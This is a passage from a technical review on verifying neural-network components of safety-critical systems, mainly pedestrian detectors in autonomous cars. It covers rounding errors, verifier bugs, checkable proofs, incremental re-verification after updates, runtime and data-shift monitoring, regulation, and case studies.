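Most verification methods are based on exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it first and then adding 1 gives 1.

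Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance for rounding error and once with a tolerance of one in a million, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

An allowance for error widens the limits, which changes the query. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample that satisfied only the widened limits. For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie inside the region, with no allowance. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, they gave the tool its points but did not use the counterexample against other tools' proofs.

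The simplest way to allow for rounding error in a safety case is to leave a margin in the property. In the two-neuron example, y reaches exactly 1, so a tiny rounding error could break the property "y is at most 1", but "y is at most 1.5" would still hold despite an error of up to 0.5. The team can also choose a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

Another option is to verify the code that performs the calculation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test cases for tools that attempt this. They are pieces of C code, from single activation functions to complete networks, and the right answer for each is known.

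#### The verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN were scored as incorrect. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. Another tool, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out.

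Some tools do not produce proofs. SobolBox estimates the range of a model's output by sampling inputs, and its developer describes its "unsat" results as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 it reported that 795 of 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers were true. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 647 of the same 1,080 properties, so the two tools conflict on at least 362. An assessor should therefore read a tool's documentation before accepting its results as "verified".

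Benchmarks can hide such errors. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries on the vision transformers, and the next-highest total was 123, by α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's developers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a program that always printed "unsat" would have received the same score as ACT. ACT may still have a better method for these networks, but it also had 10 incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

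Two benchmarks test for errors more directly. The first uses 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, so the right answers are known. Four tools got all 100 right. The second contains counterexamples placed where common search methods are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the second benchmark's 60 queries correctly and one incorrectly, and NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results.

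Trust is also a concern with the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, because its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding system. The scoring recorded no incorrect results for it, but that record covers only the competition's queries, so an assessor could not infer from it that the tool's next proof would be correct.

Running a second verifier gives some protection if the two do not share code. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same library for its bounds as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both. A team can also run the model on random inputs from the region and check that every neuron's value stays within the verifier's bounds. If a value falls outside by more than a rounding error, the bounds are wrong.

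#### The vehicle runs a different model

Developers often change a network after training it. To make it faster, they may store each weight as one of 256 values, remove small weights or merge layers. If this changed one weight in the two-neuron example from 1 to 1.02, y could reach 1.02, and a proof that y is at most 1 would no longer apply. A proof may also not apply if the software around the model differs, for instance if the car scales brightness differently from the code that prepared the images for the verifier.

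The team should therefore verify the final file, after all conversions, and record its digital fingerprint so that an assessor can compare it with the file in the vehicle. Commercial software can support part of this process. For example, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* runs the verifier on networks in ONNX, a common exchange format, as one step of a longer project on verifying and deploying them.

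A gap remains between the file and the instructions that the processor carries out. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft software engineers deal with it. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, a proof about a program's source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. Engineers can use CompCert, a compiler mathematically proven to preserve a program's behaviour, along with tools that rule out source-code errors that would invalidate that proof. Nobody has an equally complete set of tools for a large neural network running on a graphics processor.

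### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier outputs a proof of its result, an assessor does not have to trust the verifier, because a separate program can check each step of the proof. This program can be small because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

For the claim that y is at most 1.5, the written proof could contain the split and a short calculation for each case:

1. Either x1 ≥ x2 or x1 ≤ x2.
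2. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = x1 − x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
3. If x1 ≤ x2, then y = x2 − x1. Adding x2 ≤ 1 and −x1 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each formula for y follows from the network's weights, and that the sums are correct. This check does not depend on how the verifier arrived at the split. The checker can also use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof but not from the network in the car.

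For a real network, each case may combine thousands of conditions, and there may be hundreds of thousands of cases. The proof can become too large to store or too slow to check. Ladner and colleagues point to a growing body of research on producing such proofs and would like to require them in the competition eventually. In 2026, however, a tool could still score points by reporting "unsat" without any evidence.

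It would be better still to connect these results to a proof assistant, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs about a whole system. Daggitt (2026) explains why the obvious method, writing the network out in the proof assistant, fails. Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, which may crash the proof assistant. PyTorch, which many developers use to build networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each would need an exact definition.

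A checked proof removes most of the doubt about the verifier. The assessor still has to examine the property, the region and the match with the deployed model, because the checker does not test any of them.

### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

A counterexample shows that a property can fail, but not how common failures are. For the property "y is at most 0.8", the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is a counterexample, but most other points satisfy the property. When the model has few inputs, a team can measure the share of the input region that is unsafe by dividing the region into boxes and verifying each one.

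Dividing each input's range in the example into ten equal parts gives 100 boxes. In 94 of them, interval bounds prove that y is at most 0.8. In two boxes at opposite corners, y is above 0.8 everywhere except at a single point. The other four contain both safe and unsafe inputs. The unsafe share is therefore between 2% and 6%, and its exact value is 4%. Smaller boxes would give tighter bounds.

An engineer can use the list of unsafe boxes to block the component in those conditions or to collect more training data for them. NNV, another tool in the competition, can calculate the complete set of counterexamples for some networks.

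The 4% is a share of the area, not a failure rate. To bound the failure rate, the team has to weight the boxes by the operational profile. If the six boxes not proved safe contain 0.5% of the inputs met in use, the property fails on at most 0.5% of those inputs. This bound needs no further testing of the model, but it depends on the profile being right.

This method does not work for images because they require far too many boxes. The team can instead sample random inputs from the neighbourhood of an image. If 3,000 samples produce no failure, the unsafe share of that neighbourhood is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This result applies to random sensor noise but not to deliberate attacks.

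## Repeating the verification during operation

A proof about a trained model stays valid as long as the weights, the property and the set of inputs stay the same. Repeating the verification is useful because at least one of these usually changes while a product is in service. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) point out in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a broken assumption can invalidate earlier verification. They recommend writing down every assumption so that people can recognise when one fails.

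A verifier can prove that the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose retraining changes it to:

y = ReLU(1.1x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.9x1)

The old proof relied on y being the distance between the inputs, which is no longer true. Splitting on both neurons gives a new proof.

| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Largest possible value |
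|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0.2x1 | 0.2 |
| Active | Inactive | 1.1x1 − x2 | 1.1 |
| Inactive | Active | x2 − 0.9x1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The maximum has risen from 1 to 1.1, so the property still holds. Now suppose the weights stay as they were, but a new sensor lets the inputs go up to 2. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, y is 2, so the property fails on the wider set. The old proof is still correct for inputs up to 1, but the system can now receive larger ones.

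### Changes that undo a proof

| Change | Effect on the existing proof | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | It covers only the old weights | Verify the new model, reusing the old proof where possible |
| Compression or conversion to another format | It covers only the original file | Verify the converted file |
| New processor or software library | It is still true in exact arithmetic, but rounding may differ | Check that the margin in the property exceeds the rounding differences |
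| New camera or image processing | The old input set may not include the new images | Redefine the input set and verify again |
| Stricter property | It may be too weak | Compare the new limit with the bound in the old result |
| Wider operating domain | It covers only the old part | Verify the added part |
| Fault found in the verifier | It may be false | Check the stored proof independently, or use another verifier |

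The team should store the bound as well as the verdict. If the limit on y falls from 1.5 to 1.2, a record that y is at most 1 immediately shows that the new limit holds, which a record stating only "proved" would not. Stored proofs also help if the verifier turns out to have a fault, because a separate program can check them without repeating the search. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have strengthened the independent checking of proofs from Marabou, a widely used verifier.

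A proof still holds if the property is loosened or the input set is narrowed. It also holds if some inputs become more or less frequent, since it covers rare and common inputs equally. If a car moves to a town with more night driving, its proofs remain valid, but its measured failure rate may no longer be accurate. The team then needs to run new tests but doesn't need to repeat the formal verification.

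To decide which proofs an update affects, the team needs a record of what each proof depends on. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes a version record that identifies which results still apply after an update and which ones engineers must establish again. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), on the joint design of hardware and software, proves that keeping old results is safe under certain conditions, including that the record of dependencies is complete. This condition is easy to break. If nobody recorded that a proof assumes a certain brightness scaling, a programmer can change the scaling without anyone realising that the proof no longer applies.

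### Calendar or trigger

A team can repeat verification at fixed intervals or whenever a listed change occurs. Fixed intervals are easier to audit, but each change stays unverified until the next check. With checks every 90 days, that takes 45 days on average.

Suppose each of 10,000 cars drives one hour a day and meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, giving the fleet 100 encounters a day. A new kind of street lighting affects 5% of these encounters, and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians under it. The radar independently misses 1%, so both miss the same pedestrian 0.01 times a day on average (100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01). Over 45 days, the expected total is 0.45 missed pedestrians, compared with at most 0.02 if a trigger leads the company to restrict the cars within two days.

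Triggers for repeating the verification depend on somebody noticing a change. A supplier may update a library without telling the car maker, or a technician may install the wrong file. Scheduled checks are a good way to catch these cases, and they can take much less work than a new proof. The team can compare the digital fingerprint of the model in the vehicle with that of the verified file, then confirm each recorded assumption.

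Undecided queries are also worth rerunning once a year, even if they are unchanged, because verifiers improve and a newer one may settle a query that timed out before. Repeating successful queries adds little unless the new verifier is independent of the old one.

### Reusing the old proof

Verifying an updated model from scratch can take as long as the original verification. Incremental verification reduces this time by reusing information from the old proof. The simplest forms are worth trying first.

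#### Using the margin

Sometimes the old result leaves enough margin to show that the property still holds after retraining. Retraining changed one weight in each of the two neurons by 0.1, and x1 is at most 1, so each neuron's output changes by at most 0.1. The new y therefore differs from the old one by at most 0.2. The old y was at most 1, so the new one is at most 1.2, which proves the property without splitting any neurons. Differential verification applies this idea to larger networks. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) classifies it as an offline check that bounds the difference between the outputs of two fixed networks.

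A similar calculation works for a wider operating domain. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. In the original network, y changes by at most the sum of the changes in x1 and x2. If the inputs can go up to 1.2 instead of 1, every new point is within 0.2 of an old one in each input, so y is at most 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. For inputs up to 2, the same calculation gives a bound of 3, which is too loose to prove the required property, so the team has to run the verifier.

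The method is conservative and can confirm the property only for inputs up to 1.25, although the property holds up to 1.5. Large networks can also have large Lipschitz constants. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example in which the constant is 100, so moving the input by 0.02 could move the output by as much as 2.

#### Checking one layer at a time

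Cheng and Yan also reuse the ranges that a verifier calculates for each layer. Suppose the old proof showed that any values inside a certain range at layer 2 lead to a safe output. If the wider input set still produces only values inside that range, the rest of the old proof applies. The verifier then only has to check the first two layers instead of the whole network.

Their example has a neuron that the old proof limits to between 0 and 12. When both inputs may go up to 1.1 instead of 1, interval bounds give a new upper limit of 12.4, which is outside that range. The old range was loose, however, and a more precise method can show that it still covers the new inputs. An exact calculation on those two layers gives a true maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

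Retraining may change all the weights, so the verifier checks every layer separately. For each layer, it checks that inputs in the old range produce outputs in the next old range. These checks can run in parallel. If a layer fails, the verifier widens the range at that point and continues forward until the values fit inside an old range again. In the worst case they never do, and the team has to verify the whole network again.

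Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car with a camera and a neural network that chose the next point to drive towards. They recorded the range of values for each neuron after the convolutional layers, which process the image first, and added a buffer to each range. While the car drove around a track, a monitor recorded any values outside these ranges, and those values defined the wider domain for the next proof. The property still held in every case, and re-verification was much faster than the original verification.

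The experiment was small, with four re-verification cases. The proofs covered only the layers after convolution, a restriction Cheng and Yan attribute mainly to the limits of existing verifiers. They also kept the convolutional weights fixed during retraining. For retrained networks, the published time is that of the slowest parallel check, so the total computing time across all checks was higher.

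#### Templates for compressed models

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, address the verification of compressed networks. Their tool, FANC, first finds templates, which are regions of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the original network always gives a safe output. FANC then adjusts the templates for the compressed network, and the verifier runs on that network up to the middle layer. If the values there fall inside an adjusted template, the property is proved and the verifier can stop. Otherwise it continues to the end of the network.

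Templates do not always speed up verification. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied them across different networks, properties, data sets and training methods. The share of queries in which the values fell inside a template varied widely, and in some cases a speed-up was very unlikely. Their tool spreads templates over several layers and uses none if they seem unlikely to save time. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method.

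#### Reusing the case splits

A branch-and-bound proof also contains information about which neurons were worth splitting. IVAN, the tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), uses this in four steps:

1. Save the tree of splits from the original proof.
2. Remove splits that barely tightened the bounds.
3. Calculate new bounds for the updated network in each remaining case.
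4. Split any case that is still undecided, giving preference to neurons that were useful the first time.

In their small example, starting afresh takes nine bound calculations. Reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the shortened tree takes three.

The method is sound for any new weights. Each split only separates the inputs that make a neuron active from those that do not, so the cases always cover every input. If the old tree suits the new network badly, the proof only takes longer.

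IVAN can be slower than starting afresh when the network has changed a lot. Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in five networks. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting afresh. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, and on one it took about 1.75 times as long. A practical rule is to run both methods on a few queries before choosing one for the rest.

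In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved the order in which the verifier examines the saved cases. Their tool, Olive, starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. This saves a lot of time when a counterexample exists, since the verifier can stop once it finds one. When the property is true, the verifier has to examine every case, and Olive is about as fast as IVAN.

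| Method | Change to the model or inputs | Time or speed-up compared with the original or a fresh proof |
|---|---|---|
| Layer ranges, Cheng and Yan | Wider input set | 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time |
| Layer ranges, Cheng and Yan | Fine-tuning | 4.19% to 37.52% of the original time, in parallel |
| Templates (FANC), Ugare and colleagues | Less precise weights | Median 1.55 times as fast, at most 4.1 |
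| Templates (FANC), Ugare and colleagues | 10% to 90% of weights removed | Median 1.48 times as fast, at most 2.8 |
| Case splits (IVAN), Ugare and colleagues | Less precise weights in image classifiers | 2.4 times as fast on average, at most 43 |
| Case splits (IVAN), Ugare and colleagues | Less precise weights in ACAS Xu | 3.8 times as fast on average |
| Ordered case splits (Olive), Zhang and colleagues | Less precise or removed weights | 1.7 to 36 times as fast on average, depending on the model |

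The rows are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues also chose their 1,445 queries so that the original proof contained many splits, which favours reuse. In their experiment, α,β-CROWN started from scratch on each query and was rarely much faster than basic branch and bound. But they list only ordinary processors for the test machine, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from graphics processors. A fresh run of a leading verifier on graphics processors may therefore be as fast as an incremental method built on a slower verifier.

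#### Reuse that needs an unchanged network

Some information from an old proof remains valid only if the network's weights have not changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. The paper proves that these conflicts remain valid if the network stays the same and the new query is narrower than the old one.

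The two-neuron network shows why both conditions matter. In the original network, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive, so a verifier could save that combination as impossible. After retraining, both neurons output 0.1 when x1 and x2 are 1. A verifier that still ruled out the combination would skip part of the input space and might wrongly report a proof.

Conflict reuse helps after a failure. If the property fails for inputs up to 2, the team may want to find the largest range on which it holds, which is inputs up to 1.5. Each narrower query can use the conflicts from wider ones. In a similar search for the largest safe change to images of digits, Elsaleh and colleagues reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. When they divided difficult queries for a spacecraft docking system into smaller ones, the average fell from 84 to 44 seconds.

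### Components that keep learning

Supervised-learning components usually learn before release because training takes a large amount of labelled data. If a component continues to learn in the vehicle, its weights may change after every few images, and after each change the previous proof no longer applies. *Reference-Tail Trust* lists several methods that adapt a model during operation and gives their guarantee for each use as "none".

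The simplest solution is to separate learning from use. The vehicle runs a fixed, verified model while a copy learns in the background. The copy replaces the model only after it has passed the same data checks, tests and proofs as any other release. This slows adaptation somewhat, but the assessor only has to deal with ordinary retraining.

If the component has to adapt immediately, the team can verify a range of weights in advance. Suppose each of the four weights in the two-neuron network may vary by 0.1 in either direction. If one neuron is active, y is at most 1.1, and if both are active, y is at most 0.4. The property therefore holds for every network in this range, including the retrained one. The software only has to check that the weights are still within the range, which takes almost no time.

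Wei and Liu (2021) use such ranges in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. At every step, the system can use the network's output only after a successful check, and otherwise has to stop for repairs. Their main test used a network that predicted a person's movements and learned continuously. Each range was five times as wide as the largest change in a single update, and the software could prepare the next range in the background. Checking an update took 0.43 seconds on average, compared with 11.55 seconds for verifying from scratch.

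However, the faster method verified only 93.1% of the input set, and the slower one 93.7%. The rest was undecided, so under the paper's rule the system would have had to stop. The times are also long for a car, which travels more than four metres in 0.43 seconds at 36 kilometres per hour. In a separate image-classification test, the faster method took 7.8 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel 78 metres.

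*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines a safe update mechanism as one that keeps a property within its limit, whatever new data it receives. The starting model must already meet the limit, since the new data set could be empty. An algorithm that never changes the model also satisfies the definition, so a safety assessment must also consider how much the model can still learn. The property is an average over the data, which can hide a worse result for a small group.

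An outside supplier may not want to reveal the weights of an updated model. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that a new model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways. A car maker could use such a proof to confirm that a change was as limited as the supplier claimed, but would still have to verify that the changed model is safe.

### Monitoring for triggers

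The team has to look for changes in the streets because, unlike most changes to the model, they leave no record in the company's own systems. Cheng and Yan note that the safety guidelines UL 4600 and ISO/TR 4804 explicitly suggest monitoring abnormal cases in operation. Different monitors detect different problems, and only some alarms require a new proof.

#### Checking individual outputs

A runtime check applies a clause of the partial specification to each output as the component produces it. For example, if a detector has found a pedestrian in five consecutive frames and nothing has passed in front of the pedestrian, it should also find the pedestrian in the next frame. If it doesn't, the software can keep the pedestrian's last position for a moment and let the car brake.

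Unlike a verifier, this check does not depend on the size of the network and works on any image the camera records. But it covers only outputs that have already occurred. If conditions stay the same, a million independent checks without a violation would support an upper limit of about 3 violations per million, with 95% confidence, whereas a proof rules out every violation in its input set. The check also cannot help a pedestrian the detector never found.

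Even rare false alarms matter. At 10 frames per second, a check that wrongly raises an alarm once in 100,000 frames does so about every 2.8 hours. That may be acceptable if the vehicle responds by slowing down slightly, but not if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway. The team should record each violation, and a cluster of real violations is a reason to look for a fault in the model or a missing condition in the data.

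#### Checking the assumptions of the proof

Cheng and Yan's monitor is more closely connected to the proof because it detects neuron values outside the ranges assumed in the proof. If an image produces such values, the output may be right, but the car should treat it as unverified.

Without a buffer, this monitor raises far too many alarms. If a neuron's range comes from n training images, a new image of the same kind has a probability of up to 2 ÷ (n + 1) of falling outside it. With 70,000 training images and 1,000 neurons, up to 2.9% of ordinary images could raise an alarm, or about 1,000 an hour at 10 frames per second. A wider buffer reduces alarms, but the verifier must then prove the property over a larger region.

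The monitor can also miss an unfamiliar image if each neuron stays within its own range but the combination of values is new. The proof still covers such an image because it covers every combination inside the ranges. But the tests may have included nothing like it, so the image still matters for the failure rate.

#### Detecting shifts in the data

Shift detection compares a group of recent inputs with the original data. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

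D = largest value of |F(v) − G(v)|

F(v) is the share of the original images with a measurement of at most v, such as a brightness level, and G(v) is the share of recent images. The software raises an alarm if D exceeds:

c × √(1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ m)

Here n and m are the numbers of original and recent images, and c = 1.36 gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

Suppose 20% of the 10,000 original images are darker than a certain level, compared with 32% of the recent ones, and the gap is smaller at every other level. D is then 0.12. With 1,000 recent images the threshold is 0.045, so the shift raises an alarm. With only 100 recent images the threshold is 0.137, and the software does not detect the same shift.

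A 5% false alarm rate is too high for a fleet. If 10,000 cars each run one test a day, about 500 will raise a false alarm every day. Raising c to 2.58 reduces this to about one false alarm a month across the fleet. The threshold for 1,000 images rises to 0.086, which is still low enough to detect the gap of 0.12. As with test images, the recent images should come from many separate drives.

Changes that affect only a small share of images are harder to detect. If a new type of mobility scooter appears in 1% of images, it can change D by at most about 0.01. With 10,000 original images and c = 1.36, the threshold never falls below 0.0136, no matter how many recent images the team collects. A fleet could therefore pass this test every day even if the detector missed every person on such a scooter.

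#### SafeML

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses statistical distances to judge whether a classifier is still reliable when the correct labels are unknown. Before release, the team stores the distribution of the input features for each class in trusted data. In operation, the software then follows these steps:

1. Collect a batch of inputs and sort them by the class that the classifier assigns.
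2. Measure the distance between each class in the batch and the same class in the trusted data.
3. Use the distances to estimate how far the classifier's accuracy may have fallen.
4. Continue if the estimate is good, collect more data if it is doubtful, and hand over to a person if it is poor.

Besides the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, SafeML can use several others, including the Wasserstein distance, which in one dimension is the area between the curves F and G. If 12% of the images lose contrast, D could be 0.12 whether they lose a little or nearly all of it, but the Wasserstein distance is larger when they lose more. No single distance is best for every shift, so the team should compare them on labelled data with known changes, such as rain of different strengths.

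The method needs little computing power and no access to the weights. Its main weakness is that it sorts the batch by the classifier's own answers. Suppose 10,000 images include 500 with a pedestrian, and the detector misses 100 of these in fog. The missed images go into the "no" class with 9,500 empty streets, where they make up about 1% and hardly affect the distance. The "yes" class contains only the 400 pedestrians the detector found, and these probably look much like the original ones. SafeML may therefore report a small distance although the miss rate is 20%.

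A large distance can also be harmless. For example, autumn leaves change the colours of a street without necessarily making pedestrians harder to detect. After an alarm, the team should label a random sample of recent images and estimate the miss rate again. The team needs a new proof only if the new images lie outside the verified input set or it decides to retrain the model.

### A re-verification plan

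The safety case should state in advance who responds to each trigger, how quickly, and what the vehicles do in the meantime. A plan for the pedestrian detector might include:

| Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Fallback while the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or converted model | Head of model development | Before release | Vehicles keep the previous verified version |
| Repeated values outside the verified ranges | Monitoring engineer | Review within 1 day, new proof within 14 | Lower speed in the affected conditions, or driver takes over |
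| Shift alarm | Data manager | Review within 2 days, labelled sample within 14 | Restrict the operating domain if the first review finds missed pedestrians |
| Fault in the verifier | Verification engineer | List of affected proofs within 2 days, new check within 14 | Treat those proofs as missing and apply the restrictions that depend on them |
| Stricter property after an incident | Safety manager | Restriction within 1 day, new proof before it is lifted | Disable the function in similar situations |
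| Fingerprint does not match the verified file | Fleet operator | Immediately | Take the vehicle out of automated service |

These deadlines are illustrative. A company should derive its own from the number of encounters its vehicles have each day and the harm a missed pedestrian could cause, as in the street-lighting example.

Returning to the previous version is a good fallback when the new model caused the problem, but not when the streets have changed, because the old model would run on the same streets. In that case, the company has to restrict the vehicles' operation or rely on another safeguard. Any fallback also needs evidence that it is safe, since braking on radar alone may produce more false alarms, and handing control to a driver works only if the driver has time to react.

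The plan should also cover a failed or undecided proof, and it should state that the fallback stays in place if the deadline passes without a result. Without this rule, staff under pressure may treat a timeout as a temporary technical problem and lift the restriction, even though the property may be false.

### Rules on changing released models

Regulators have begun to let companies obtain approval for some changes in advance. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

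- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a lung nodule detector on images from new scanners. The protocol might require a minimum detection rate for each scanner and a proof that small brightness changes do not alter the result on a fixed set of images. If the retrained model failed either condition, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The guidance does not require formal proof, but a re-verification plan fits well into the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

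The EU AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

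A provider therefore has good reason to describe the limits of future updates before release. An assessor can check a stated range of weights, a fixed set of properties and a maximum miss rate for each group, but "the model will improve over time" is too vague to evaluate. Providers of high-risk systems also need a plan for monitoring them after release, and that plan can include the triggers above.

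For ordinary cars, countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156 require makers to have a system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the maker must assess whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval, and record the result. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not specify how to verify a retrained neural network, so the maker has to justify the choice of proofs and tests in the safety case.

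## What case studies have tested

The review by Silva Neto and colleagues identifies nine works that propose a method without a case study, including Salay and Czarnecki's paper. It draws no strong conclusion about whether such methods improve safety. None of the studies described here takes one component through all four steps and measures the result, although several carry out one or two of the steps.

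The review also lists many works that do report case studies, nearly all with positive results. It names only six works that their own developers thought had fallen short. These results probably make the methods look better than they are, since researchers usually test their own methods and unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published.

### What a case study can show

People use "validated" for three quite different claims about a verification method, and each needs its own evidence.

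| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the method | A team that did not design it completes every step and records the hours, and a second team reaches similar findings | A worked example by the designers |
| The method finds faults | The share of known faults found and the number of false alarms, compared with another method given the same effort | A list of faults found, with no count of those missed |
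| The method lowers failures in service | Failures per encounter with and without the method, under the same conditions | A good test result before release |

A method can succeed on one claim and fail on the next. For example, a team could find 30 of 40 known faults in a pedestrian detector, retrain it to remove them, and make it worse at detecting people it used to detect. Fault counts can also mislead if a spelling mistake in a document counts as much as a training set without wheelchair users. The people running a trial should therefore rate each fault by the harm it could cause before the search begins.

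### Pedestrians at crossings

The most detailed trial of data assessment is by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They considered a self-driving car approaching a crossing on a British road in daylight. The car has to stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so they required the detector to find pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, to miss each person in at most one frame out of five, and to place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

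The 50-metre requirement is based on a speed of 60 kilometres per hour and comfortable braking of 20 kilometres per hour per second. Stopping at that rate takes 25 metres, and the remaining 25 metres give the system about 1.5 seconds to react.

Gauerhof and colleagues then wrote 14 requirements for the data and checked a public set of driving videos, JAAD, against them. They judged only two satisfied, on the image format and the position of the camera. The other checks exposed many gaps:

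| Subject of the requirement | What the check found |
|---|---|
| British crossings | No British locations, and no pelican crossings, which have signals that pedestrians operate |
| Kinds of pedestrian | No people with disabilities, nobody carrying an umbrella, and too little variety in skin colour |
| Weather, light and movement | Some rain and snow, but no fog, no sunset and nobody running |
| Distance | Most pedestrians much closer than 50 metres |
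| Worn or faulty cameras | No examples |
| Accuracy of the labels | Little information about how anyone had drawn or checked the boxes |

One of the two passes, on image format, is doubtful. The requirement exists because lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, but the check compared only resolution. Gauerhof and colleagues themselves note that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras instead of the sensors usual in autonomous vehicles. A second assessor might well have failed the data on this point, which is a good reason to have two teams apply the same requirements independently.

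They also trained a neural network on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate. Allowing a detector more false alarms reduces the number of pedestrians it misses, so this measure takes the geometric mean of the miss rates at several false-alarm rates. If a detector misses 60%, 30% and 15% of pedestrians at three false-alarm rates, its log-average miss rate is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 30%.

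| Height in the image | Nothing hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 pixels | 46.8% | 62.2% |
| 75 to 100 pixels | 20.2% | 36.5% |
| 100 to 200 pixels | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| 200 to 400 pixels | 7.5% | 19.1% |

The people who appear smallest in the image matter most here, because the car has to detect people from 50 metres. With a camera like the one used for KITTI, a person 1.7 metres tall would be 40 pixels high at 30 metres but only 24 pixels high at 50 metres, which is below the smallest size in the table. The figures would differ for another camera, but the test results need to be broken down by distance as well as by height in pixels.

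The results for snow are harder to interpret. Fully visible pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall had a log-average miss rate of 39.3% in snow, better than the 46.8% for all conditions. But the snow was lying on the ground, not falling, and most of the videos came from one location. The difference could easily come from the streets or the people in those videos.

This trial supports the claim that data assessment finds faults, since it exposed serious gaps before anyone put the detector in a car. It does not show how many gaps the assessors missed, or whether an experienced team would have found the same ones without the 14 requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues did not collect the missing images and retrain the network. They could not test the limit of one missed frame in five, and they left verification and deployment to later work.

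### Railway signals

Boulineau, another researcher in Silva Neto and colleagues' review, classified the ways a labelled data set can fail and applied the classification to a train control system that recognises trackside signals. This case complements the pedestrian study because signals have exact definitions. A label that does not match the signal showing is wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether somebody pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The classification helps a team plan its checks, but applying it to a system does not show that the system fails less often as a result.

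*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* also describes tests of a way to measure uncertainty in detecting railway signals, using a new set of images taken from the train driver's viewpoint. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide how much to enlarge a model's answer so that it contains the truth at a chosen rate. For example, engineers could take 199 detected signals, measure how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole signal, and sort these margins. If they enlarge every new box by the 180th smallest margin, it will contain the signal at least 90% of the time, provided that the new images come from the same distribution. Enlarging boxes does not help when the detector misses a signal entirely.

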